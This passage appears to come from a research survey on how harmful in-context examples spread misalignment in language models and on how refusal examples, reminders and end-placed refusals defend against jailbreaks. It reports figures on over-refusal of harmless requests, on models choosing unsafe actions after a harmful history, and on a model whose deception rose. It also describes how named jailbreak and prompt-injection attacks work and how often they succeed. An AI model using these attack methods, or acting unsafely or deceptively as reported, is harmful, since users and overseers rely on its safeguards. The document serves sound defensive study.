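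The experiments show when bad behavior spreads from the context to new answers. They do not measure an attack success rate, or whether a model will help with a harmful request, because the users in the examples ask ordinary questions that receive harmful answers, and most of the 64 test questions are harmless too.

### The same answers in two formats

The demonstration version contains eight user questions, each followed by a harmful answer, and ends with a new question and an empty space for the response. The document version keeps the eight answers word for word and in the same order, but leaves out the questions and introduces the answers as snippets to consult.

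Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses for alignment and coherence, using the thresholds described earlier. Incoherent responses stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned. This rule could have hidden failures in the document version, which tended to produce more incoherent responses. But when the researchers ignored coherence, the gap between the two versions grew slightly, to 34.4 points for finance and 33.4 for extreme sports.

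A single set of eight answers might be unusually persuasive, so the researchers drew ten sets for each subject, with no answer in more than one set. They tested every set in both formats on all 64 questions, which gave 640 responses per format and subject. The table shows misalignment rates in percent.

| Subject of the advice | Demonstrations | Documents | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
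| Finance | 30.6 | 0.6 | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3 | 0.8 | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |

For both subjects, all ten sets produced more misaligned answers when presented as demonstrations. If the format made no difference, each set would be equally likely to produce more misaligned answers in either format, and the chance of all ten differing in the same direction would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

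The researchers also tried 35 new questions and four layouts: Markdown headings, XML tags, JSON records and a plain transcript. The gaps were larger, from 51 to 68 points, because these questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits. The document version stayed at 0% in seven of the eight combinations of subject and layout, but reached 11.4% for sports advice in the plain transcript. This is only one result, but a plain transcript is also the layout a prompted base model usually continues.

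### Requests to continue

The two versions differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues changed one feature at a time, using one set of financial advice and 128 responses per version.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0.0 |
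| Questions and answers labeled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| Log of an assistant's answers, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3 |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0 |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label presented the answers as mistakes or as someone else's. Documents led to more harmful output than the demonstrations did when the prompt asked Gemini to continue their style. Demonstrations don't contain this request, but the empty response at the end, in the same format, seems to imply it.

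The request alone does not cause misaligned answers. In another test, the researchers paired each harmful snippet with a safe one on the same subject, matched to within two words in length, and used only the 35 unrelated questions from the original set. With the request, harmful snippets led to misaligned answers 54.3% of the time for both finance and sports, while safe snippets never did. Without the request, the rate for harmful snippets was 0% for finance and 1.4% for sports. The effect therefore requires both harmful content and a reason to continue it.

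These rates may be too low. Opus missed few misaligned answers in the main comparison but many in the later experiments on message roles, retrieval and attacks. A person who did not know the conditions checked 80 responses from those later experiments, a sample weighted toward difficult cases, and found 34 misaligned answers, of which Opus had identified 14. The 20 it missed all came from prompts with a continuation request or an attack, so the true differences are probably larger than the reported ones.

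### Why quoting changes the effect

These results are compatible with document framing, in which the model continues the harmful document itself. In evidence framing, the document is quoted inside another text, usually a conversation with an assistant, and the model continues that text instead.

If a prompt contains only a newspaper column of reckless advice and stops after a new reader's letter, the likely continuation is the columnist's reply. The same column could instead appear in a conversation where a visitor shows it to a librarian and then asks a question. The likely continuation is then the librarian's answer, because the librarian is the next person to speak.

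The mixture model from earlier gives the same result. Reckless answers are more probable from a careless assistant than from a careful one, so eight demonstrations, each with strength Δ = 1, add 8 to the log-odds of the harmful distribution. But a careful assistant is about as likely as a careless one to receive a document full of reckless advice, so the same answers add roughly 0 when they are quoted in a document. A request to continue the document makes the quotations informative again, because it implies that the response will resemble them.

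Fine-tuning offers a partial parallel. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used web documents about villains, domination and similar themes as answers to invented prompts. When instruction-tuned models were trained on these human-written texts, the most misaligned model gave 4.6% misaligned answers, and about a third of its answers were incoherent. Training on newly generated question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents produced up to 11% misaligned answers, with far less incoherence. Exposure to harmful subjects thus produced less misalignment than examples of an assistant behaving badly, although the style of machine-written text may also have contributed to the difference.

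Training on stories can nevertheless change how an assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 2,000 of them about sabotage. When a user was rude, the resulting model recommended an unsafe option in 8% to 64% of responses, depending on the scenario, while the original model almost never did. Framing harmful text as a document during training therefore doesn't reliably keep the assistant from adopting the behavior in it.

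### Earlier answers and tool outputs

Chat software marks each message with a role, such as user, assistant or tool. A tool message contains the output of a program the model has called, for example a search engine. Liu and colleagues put the same harmful answers in either earlier assistant messages or tool messages. They tested each placement with and without a final request to continue the pattern. The table gives misalignment rates in percent on the 35 new questions, first without the request and then with it.

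| Safety-trained model | Subject | Assistant messages | Tool messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Finance | 4.8 → 52.4 | 0.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Sports | 1.0 → 45.7 | 1.0 → 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 0.0 → 35.2 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | Sports | 0.0 → 19.0 | 0.0 → 1.9 |

Gemini followed the request almost equally well whether the harmful answers appeared in assistant messages or tool messages, while Grok followed it only when they appeared to be its own. For finance, the interaction (the rise for assistant messages minus the rise for tool messages) is about 3 points on Gemini and 34 on Grok. The Grok result is less certain than its size suggests, because it was not statistically significant in one of the tests after correction for multiple comparisons.

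Without the request, earlier assistant messages had little effect on either model. This is surprising for Gemini, since demonstrations written inside a single user message gave misalignment rates above 50% on the same questions. A written imitation of a conversation can therefore have more effect than a real message history, though the reason is unclear.

Grok's resistance to tool messages may also depend on the style of the text. Ye and colleagues tested an attack on six safety-trained OpenAI models in which the user's message included invented reasoning that imitated the model's own. The attack succeeded 61% of the time. When the reasoning was reworded so that it no longer sounded like the model, the success rate fell to 10%, although the argument and the role markers stayed the same. A tool output that convincingly imitated an assistant might therefore succeed against a model that ignores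 ordinary tool outputs.

### Retrieved documents

Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Liu and colleagues built such a collection from equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and retrieved eight for each question. They gave Gemini the same eight documents with either a neutral introduction or a request to follow the behavior shown in them. About a quarter of the retrieved finance documents and nearly half of the retrieved sports documents were harmful.

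On questions about the same subject, the neutral version led to unsafe answers 1.0% of the time for finance and 2.6% for sports. The request raised these rates to 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect spread much less to other subjects. After financial documents with the request, 7 of 256 responses to the general questions were misaligned, compared with none in the neutral version, a difference that was not statistically significant.

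Evidence framing offers much less protection when the user asks for the harmful information itself. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The models received no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

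| Model | No documents | With the answer | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Correct answers are not always harmful, and safety classifiers flagged fewer responses than these figures suggest. But for every model, the classifiers flagged more responses as harmful when a document contained the answer than in any other condition. In that condition, a model can cause harm just by answering from the document as an assistant normally would, without adopting anyone's behavior. All five models were safer with random documents than with no documents, partly because they replied that the information was missing.

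Even safe documents can make a model's responses less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), the safety-trained Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% with documents that a classifier rated safe. The classifier was trained mostly on responses, so it may have missed some unsafe documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase like this only in Qwen, which sometimes responded that the documents lacked the answer and then supplied it from its own knowledge.

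### A system message that marks text as evidence

An operator can state in the system message how the model should treat the text that follows. Safety-trained models learn to prioritize this message over the user's. Liu and colleagues tested this on Gemini with a system message that described the harmful advice in the user message as untrusted evidence. Each user message also contained one of two attacks, either a direct request to continue the pattern or a false claim of authority for the advice. They used the same user messages with and without the system message.

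| Attack | Finance, without → with | Sports, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 53.3% → 0% | 49.5% → 0% |
| False authority | 40.0% → 0% | 56.2% → 0% |

Each percentage comes from 105 responses, so the zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The system message did not stop Gemini from using the material. In a separate check, the model had to find a code that appeared only in the untrusted text, and it succeeded in all 64 cases with each protective message. Without a protective message, one attack reduced the number of successes to 15 of 64.

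The researchers also tried marking the untrusted text with tags. Tags alone reduced the misalignment rate for the false-authority attack to 16.2% for finance and 13.3% for sports, but had little or no effect on the rate for the direct request. Adding a system message that explained the tags again brought every rate to zero, so the explanation seems to matter more than the tags.

These attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who can keep revising a prompt is much harder to stop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two similar defenses against prompt injection, one that marks trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection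 Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted only 66% of attacks when the attacker had the most attempts.

### Models that showed no effect

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either format, but their screening test included only 32 responses per version and subject. A model that gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, as Kimi K2.5 did after examples of false beliefs, would have about a 14% chance of giving none in 32 responses. The screening also left out the explicit continuation request, which had the largest effect on Gemini.

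Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested a similar request on 17 safety-trained models. Each of 100 scenarios listed three harmful actions that the model had supposedly already taken, then offered two safe and two unsafe next steps. The system message was either neutral or included a sentence requiring the model to act consistently with its history. Adding that sentence raised the share of unsafe choices from 0% to 96% on GPT-5.5 and from 0% to 91% on Claude Opus 4.7. When the earlier actions were safe, no model made unsafe choices more than 8% of the time with the same sentence.

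This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.5 is generally immune to a harmful history. It does not show that the model would behave the same way on unrelated questions, because the choices continued the same story. The request also came from the system message, which an ordinary user cannot edit. Small models such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose unsafe actions in 76% of scenarios even with the neutral message, so a harmful history can be enough by itself when the next decision continues it.

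A model can also change in narrower ways while its misalignment rate stays at zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) evaluated fine-tuned models on a widely used set of eight general questions and on separate tests of eight behaviors. One model scored zero on the general questions even though its deception score had risen by 0.31. Harmful examples in a prompt might likewise change behavior that the 64 questions do not cover.

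On the open instruction-tuned models, Liu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for demonstrations over documents. The highest rates, 9.6% for demonstrations and 7.7% for documents, were on Qwen3-32B with 128 sports examples, so the format made little difference there.

### Base models

None of these framing experiments, including those in the appendices of Liu and colleagues' paper, used a base model. There is reason to expect different results from a base model, which has not learned to give a system message priority. An operator could only describe the untrusted text in ordinary words, which a user can imitate.

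Safety-trained models also have a preference for harmless behavior that base models largely lack. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless and a harmful task. Most safety-trained models predicted the outcome that led to the harmless task more often, while nearly all base models treated the coin as fair. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the preference appeared during direct preference optimization. Dai and Patel found that harmless examples stopped raising harmful compliance at the same stage.

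When a safety-trained model treats reckless advice as a quotation, it can rely on habits from its training, whereas a base model has only the rest of the prompt to guide it. Framing the advice as evidence might stop a base model from copying it, but whether the model then answered safely would depend on the safety prompt. The model could also start treating a long quotation as the main document, since it must infer where the quotation ends from the wording and layout alone.

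## Safe examples as a defense against other attacks

Putting one or two example refusals before each user message made several safety-trained models from 2023 much harder to jailbreak, even with attacks that contain no harmful examples. In later tests, however, a plain safety instruction often protected models about as well or better, and attackers who adapted to the defense still often succeeded. Base models with refusals in their prompts turn down nearly all direct harmful requests, but researchers have barely tested them against jailbreaks.

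### The procedure

Wei and colleagues describe in-context defense (ICD) in three steps:

1. Collect a few harmful requests. They picked theirs at random from AdvBench.
2. Pair each request with a refusal. They sent the unmodified requests to the safety-trained Vicuna-7B and used its refusals.
3. Place the pairs before every user message, as if they were earlier turns of the conversation, and let the model respond to the whole text.

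The same pairs can serve every user and every model. The operator doesn't need access to the model's weights or its system message. Wei and colleagues used one or two pairs, repeated the selection three times, and averaged the results.

### Suffixes and rewritten requests

They first tested the defense against two attacks on four safety-trained models. One attack adds a suffix that an automated search (GCG) optimized on other models. The other (PAIR) uses a second language model to rewrite the request over several rounds. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench in percent.

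| Model | Suffix, no defense | 1 pair | 2 pairs | PAIR, no defense | 1 pair | 2 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60 | 12 | 4 | 59 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen-7B | 35 | 22 | 21 | 43 | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 2 |

On Vicuna, two example refusals in the context nearly stopped the transferred suffix but had little effect on PAIR. The suffix is a fixed string from a search that never included the refusals, so changing the context may be enough to disrupt it, while PAIR can revise a request that fails. But on Qwen, the refusals protected more against PAIR than against the suffix, so the result also depends on the model.

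### Attackers who adapt to the defense

The results for the two attacks in the table don't show how well ICD works when the attacker optimizes with the refusals already in the prompt. Such adaptive tests are more informative than fixed ones because real attackers can change their approach after a failure.

Wei and colleagues ran two such tests on the three open models. They kept the refusals in the prompt while an automated search looked for text that would work despite them. With two pairs, the average success rate fell from 65% to 40% for GCG and from 67% to 44% for AutoDAN, another search. On Vicuna, GCG still succeeded 75% of the time and AutoDAN 81%. Each search ran for only 100 steps, so a longer one might have succeeded more often.

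These searches need the model's internal probabilities, which an ordinary user of a hosted service doesn't have. But if the operator runs a public model, an attacker can guess or extract the refusals and then run the searches on a private copy.

Tests of other defenses suggest that fixed attacks can understate how vulnerable a defense is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on several defenses against prompt injection. On the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses using several kinds of adaptive attack, including attacks by humans.

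### What the defense costs

Wei and colleagues checked ordinary performance on MT-Bench and on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. With two pairs, Vicuna's GLUE score went from 70.3 to 69.8 and its MT-Bench score from 6.68 to 6.59. GPT-4 improved slightly, from 88.1 to 89.4 on GLUE and from 8.89 to 9.24 on MT-Bench. Responses took about 2% longer on Vicuna and less than 1% longer on GPT-4.

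They also argue that the defense avoids the false refusals that filters cause, but they did not test it on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Ordinary benchmarks can miss such refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a safety reminder on diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right. With the reminder, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, but their refusal rate on XSTest, which tests for false refusals, rose by 8.34 percentage points.

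Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured such refusals for ICD itself on six open models. All six appear to be safety-trained, although the paper lists two by the names of their base versions. On XSTest's harmless requests, ICD raised the share of full refusals on DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 6.8% to 11.7%. The share rose by 0.8 to 2.8 points on Gemma, Mistral and Phi, and fell by 1.6 points on Qwen2. Partial refusals on Phi rose from 8.4% to 22.4%.

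The defense barely improved safety when there was no jailbreak to stop. On average, the models accepted 18.5% of XSTest's unsafe requests without the defense and 18.1% with it, and Mistral's rate rose from 28% to 35%. In 14 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, instruction following, law and health, the defense changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points. The exception was Llama's accuracy on health questions, which fell from 53% to 36%.

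### Comparison with a safety reminder

An alternative defense, Self-Reminder, adds an instruction to the system message telling the model to respond safely. In tests by Wei and colleagues, two example refusals did at least as well as the reminder against every attack. The reminder lowered the transferred suffix's success rate on Vicuna only to 39%, and adaptive GCG's average success rate only to 55%.

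Later studies did not find a consistent advantage. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two defenses on newer safety-trained versions of Llama and Qwen and on a Mistral model. Three of its four authors had helped develop ICD. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tested safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives PAIR's success rate in percent, averaged over each study's models.

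| Study | No defense | Reminder | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2 pairs) | 37 | 31 | 16 |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | 33 | 22 | 22 |
| Yeo and colleagues | 95 | 73 | 95 |

The studies used different requests and judges, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, PAIR succeeded far more often in the tests by Yeo and colleagues, where ICD gave almost no protection. With ICD, PAIR's success rate rose slightly on Llama and Qwen and fell only from 98% to 94% on GPT-4.1-mini. The large drop that Wei and colleagues saw on GPT-4, from 20% to 2%, may therefore depend on a weaker version of the attack.

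Which defense works better also depends on the attack. Against DeepInception, which uses a fictional scene, the reminder lowered the success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 86% to 0%, while ICD lowered it only to 58%. Against a different optimized attack on the same model, ICD lowered the success rate from 63% to 12%, and the reminder lowered it to 36%. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, ICD was clearly better against ReNeLLM, with an average success rate of 20% compared with 30% for the reminder. The two defenses were within three points of each other on PAIR and four other attacks without harmful examples.

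An operator can also combine safe examples with a safety instruction. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added three example refusals to two kinds of safety instruction and applied six jailbreaks to AdvBench requests. One instruction describes the assistant as safe and harmless, the other gives it the task of responding safely, and both tell it to refuse harmful requests.

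Most of the safety gain came from the instruction. On the safety-trained Qwen3-8B, the role description alone raised the share of safe responses from 75.6% to 98.8%, and adding refusals lowered it to 96.9%. On three other safety-trained models, adding refusals to the role description raised the share by 2 to 5 points. Adding them to the task instruction lowered it on three of these four models, by up to 13.6 points. Refusals also made a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B less safe with either instruction. Averaged over all the datasets, refusals lowered the safe share by 0.9 points with the role description and 4.0 points with the task instruction, though the results varied widely.

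Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. But the two instructions are so similar that small differences in wording could also explain the results.

ICD seems to interfere less with ordinary tasks than the reminder does. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the reminder lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81% to 48%, while ICD left it at 81%. ICD also works on models that do not accept a system message, such as Gemma 2.

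### Whether the examples teach or only cue

A safe demonstration could teach a model to refuse something it would otherwise answer, or it could trigger a habit of refusing that the model already has. In safety-trained models, ICD works mostly by triggering that habit. The three models that Yeo and colleagues tested already refused every plain harmful request, so seeing another such refusal teaches them nothing new. Two examples are also far too few to define what counts as harmful. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adding three ordinary questions and answers to the role description also improved safety on most of the models, even though those examples contained no refusals.

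Examples of refusals in the prompt are less useful when an attack bypasses the model's habit of refusing. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, so the usual opening of a refusal never appears. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal examples often failed to stop these attacks. According to a model judge, the attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B was 92.5% without examples and 93.7% with them. Increasing the number of examples from 2 to 16 had little or no effect on the three models tested.

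Other examples can teach a model a new response. Xue and colleagues also wrote examples in which the assistant starts to agree but then refuses. These lowered the rate on Vicuna-7B to about 15%, though they also caused many refusals of harmless requests. Safety training made little difference to how well this worked. An "uncensored" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, benefited about as much as Vicuna-13B, so it probably learned this reversal from the examples.

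Chen and colleagues found something similar with disguised requests. Against a jailbreak called Skeleton Key, ordinary ICD lowered the average success rate from 53% to 41%. Examples of refusing requests disguised with a different jailbreak did no better. They then built a collection of 50,000 undisguised harmful requests paired with refusals, and added 100 examples of each new attack. For every user message, software retrieved the four most similar examples and put them in the prompt. This lowered Skeleton Key's success rate to 20%.

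Part of that improvement may come from the safety instruction that accompanied the retrieved examples. The method also requires the operator to know the attack already. It raised total running time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, including 13.3 seconds for retrieval, so the 2% overhead that Wei and colleagues report does not apply to every version of the defense.

### Tests on base models

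A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so examples can only draw on whatever tendency to refuse it picked up from pretraining. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how far examples can make up for the missing training. They added two safe demonstrations to the three-example URIAL prompt and gave the extended prompt to the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The added demonstrations contained a stock refusal, an explanation of why the request was harmful, or both. The table shows the percentages of harmful requests (from AdvBench) and harmless requests (from XSTest) that the models answered.

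| Base model | Type of demonstration | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stock refusal | 6 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Explanation | 6 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 4 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusal | 0 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B | Explanation | 0 | 72 |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 0 | 49 |

The prompted base models were about as safe on plain requests as many safety-trained models, but they did not fully answer up to half of the harmless requests. Using examples that gave explanations without a stock refusal reduced this failure considerably. An operator who copies refusals from a chat model, as ICD recommends, may therefore make a base model less helpful on harmless requests than it needs to be.

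The experiment did not test URIAL without the two added demonstrations, so it does not show how much of the safety comes from them. It also did not test jailbreaks, and safety on plain requests poorly predicts safety under attack. When Kim and Kim instead fine-tuned the base Llama model on similar responses, it complied with 2% to 6% of plain harmful requests but with 20% to 25% on average across four harder benchmarks, which included jailbreaks.

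Xue and colleagues may have tested one base model. They describe all their models as fine-tuned for safety, but the version of Falcon-11B they list is a pretrained model. On AdvBench, examples of ordinary refusals lowered the prefilling attack's success rate on this model from 94.2% to 63.7%, and examples that start to comply and then refuse lowered it to 0.2%. If this is a base model, examples can protect it even after its answer has started to comply, as long as they show how to recover.

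Suffix and rewriting attacks remain untested on base models with safe demonstrations. A transferred suffix might work poorly, because attackers usually optimize suffixes to overcome refusal training, which base models don't have. Rewritten requests are probably the greater risk, because the model would have to recognize the harm behind the new wording, and the two demonstrations only show refusals of plain requests.

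## Safe and harmful examples in the same prompt

When a prompt contains both refusals and harmful demonstrations, their order can matter more than their number. A few refusals at the start of the prompt weaken a short attack but do little against a long one. Placing a single refusal or a written warning after the user's request has stopped nearly all many-shot attacks in published tests. However, those tests used safety-trained models and attacks that weren't adapted to the defense. Fine-tuning on examples of the attack also works, at least for attacks of the lengths researchers have tried.

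### Refusals first, harmful examples second

Wei and colleagues tested their defense against their own attack on Vicuna-7B, a safety-trained model. Each prompt began with up to two refusals, as an operator would add them, followed by the attacker's harmful demonstrations. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Refusals | 1 harmful | 5 harmful | 10 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 45 | 87 |
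| 1 | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 56 |

Two refusals nearly stopped an attack that used one harmful demonstration. Against ten harmful demonstrations, they lowered the success rate by 31 points, but Vicuna still answered more than half of the requests. Most of the reduction came from the first refusal, and the second lowered the rate by only one to three points.

These results do not fit the log-odds sum from the inference account. According to that formula, each refusal lowers the log-odds of harmful behavior by the same amount, however many harmful examples the prompt contains. Converting the success rates to log-odds gives these changes:

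| | 1 harmful | 5 harmful | 10 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal | −1.45 | −0.29 | −1.54 |
| Second refusal | −0.70 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

If the formula held, all six numbers would be about equal. The first column is unreliable because it depends on rates of 1% and 2%, where rounding makes a large difference. But the other two columns also don't fit the formula, and they differ from each other.

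Two refusals canceled the effect of less than one harmful example when the prompt contained five, and about four when it contained ten. These estimates assume that the log-odds of success without refusals rise evenly between the measured points. If each refusal canceled one harmful example, five harmful examples with two refusals would succeed about 21% of the time, the same as three alone, and ten with two refusals would succeed about 74% of the time, the same as eight alone. The actual rates were 36% and 56%.

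The data may explain part of the mismatch. Success rates only roughly indicate the log-odds in the formula, and Wei and colleagues averaged over only three random selections of examples. The small effect of the second refusal is more consistent. Both refusals were Vicuna's own answers to plain harmful requests, so they were probably similar, and the second added little information.

A formula with diminishing returns would fit better. Dai and Patel used the logarithm of the number of examples to analyze harmful and harmless demonstrations. If the same rule applied to refusals, the second refusal would have about three fifths of the effect of the first. On Vicuna, the second refusal had about half the effect of the first when the prompt included one harmful example, less than a third with five, and less than a tenth with ten.

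### Twenty refusals against 205 harmful examples

Anil and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 2.0 with much longer attacks. They recorded the model's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand, and placed the same 20 question-refusal pairs before every attack. With 205 harmful demonstrations, adding the refusals lowered the success rate from 61% to 54%. The reduction was also small for shorter attacks, including those with as few as eight demonstrations.

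The paper's main text describes the test requests as being about deception, but its appendix describes 256 questions from all four harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate of 61% is close to the main experiment's average of 59% and well below its 73% for deception.

In that experiment, the 20 refusals offset roughly 40 harmful demonstrations, judging by how quickly the average rate rose. Each refusal therefore offset more than one harmful example, but this hardly helped because each example has so little effect in a prompt this long. More refusals might have worked better, but Anil and colleagues consider that impractical because the operator would have to adjust the defense to the length of each attack.

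They also tested a defense that used no examples. They added a paragraph before the attack warning Claude that the coming question might be meant to trick it and that it was free to refuse, and a one-sentence reminder after the final request. Together, these lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% at 205 demonstrations and kept it low at every length tested.

The researchers did not test the two warnings separately, so either the wording or the position of the reminder could explain the difference. They also left the effect on harmless requests to future work. Similarly, a system message stopped Gemini from copying reckless advice. Both models had learned to follow instructions, unlike a base model. A warning would help a base model only to the extent that texts containing such warnings usually continue with a careful answer.

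### The effect of order

Dai and Patel measured the effect of order more directly. They put 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations (not refusals) in the prompt and arranged them in five ways.

Compliance with harmful requests was highest when the harmful demonstrations came directly before the request. It was lowest when they came first or in the middle, with harmless ones after them. Random and alternating orders fell in between. On three safety-trained models, moving the harmful demonstrations from first to last raised compliance by about 35 percentage points (Gemma-4-31B), 19 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 13 (OLMo-3.1-32B). GPT-OSS-20B resisted the attack in every order.

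Harmful demonstrations had nearly the same effect at the start of the prompt as in the middle. Their effect seems to depend on whether any of them are close to the request, not on exactly how far away the rest are. This also contradicts the log-odds sum, which ignores order.

When an operator puts a safety prompt before the user's text, an attacker's examples always come last, which is the least favorable order for the operator. If base models also give more weight to recent examples, an attacker would need fewer harmful examples to override the safety prompt than the log-odds sum implies.

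Work on prompt injection supports the same conclusion. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested defenses on Google's safety-trained Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attacks were instructions hidden in retrieved text that told the model to leak a user's passport number. A description of such attacks, with examples, helped only slightly when placed before the retrieved text, while a warning placed after that text worked much better.

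Shi and colleagues name position as the main difference between the two defenses, but the defenses also differed in content. The attack tried to make the model reveal private information, and the warning specifically told it not to.

### One refusal after the request

Wei and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that an operator could put safe demonstrations after the conversation instead of before it. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a defense called SafeEnd in their 2026 study of many-shot jailbreaking. The operator's software adds one example after the user's request. The example is a short question about getting around security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal, and it is the same for every user, model and attack.

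To test the effect of position, they attacked the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the example in three different places. They also tested Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
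| No refusal | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Start of the context | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| After the request | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Moving the same refusal from the start to the end lowered the many-shot attack's success rate on HarmBench from 58.0% to 4.2%. In-context defense normally places its safe examples at the start, and even with ten of them the success rate was still 55.0%.

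SafeEnd did not weaken as the attack grew longer. The table compares each model's highest attack success rate with and without the defense, for attacks using 32 to 256 harmful demonstrations.

| Safety-trained model | No defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1 | 2.5 |

The absolute gains are much smaller on Gemini and DeepSeek because these models already resisted most of the attacks.

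The defense caused few additional refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, the refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% on Qwen. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions, it rose from 8.0% to 8.4% on Llama and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on Qwen. Chen and colleagues do not report how the models treat a harmless request that follows many harmful demonstrations.

### Why the explanation needs amending

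Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd with the fine-tuning account that they also use for the attack. According to this account, harmful demonstrations shift the model's internal activity Z for the request x, and the added refusal shifts it back:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

This can't be right as written. In Llama and Qwen, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The refusal comes after x, so the activations for x are the same with or without it, and ΔZ_safe(x) is zero.

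The refusal can, however, change the activity at later tokens. The most important is the last token before the response, because the model uses its activity there to predict the first word. If r is that position, the corrected claim is

ΔZ(r) ≈ ΔZ_harm(r) + ΔZ_safe(r)

The researchers could test this by measuring the activity at r with and without the refusal. Their plot of the drift in activity shows only the effect of harmful demonstrations.

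Even the corrected formula ignores order, so it does not explain why position matters so much. Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has concentrated the model's refusals in a small region of its internal activity. But the same argument would apply to a refusal at the start of the context, and a refusal there lowered the success rate by only 5.5 points.

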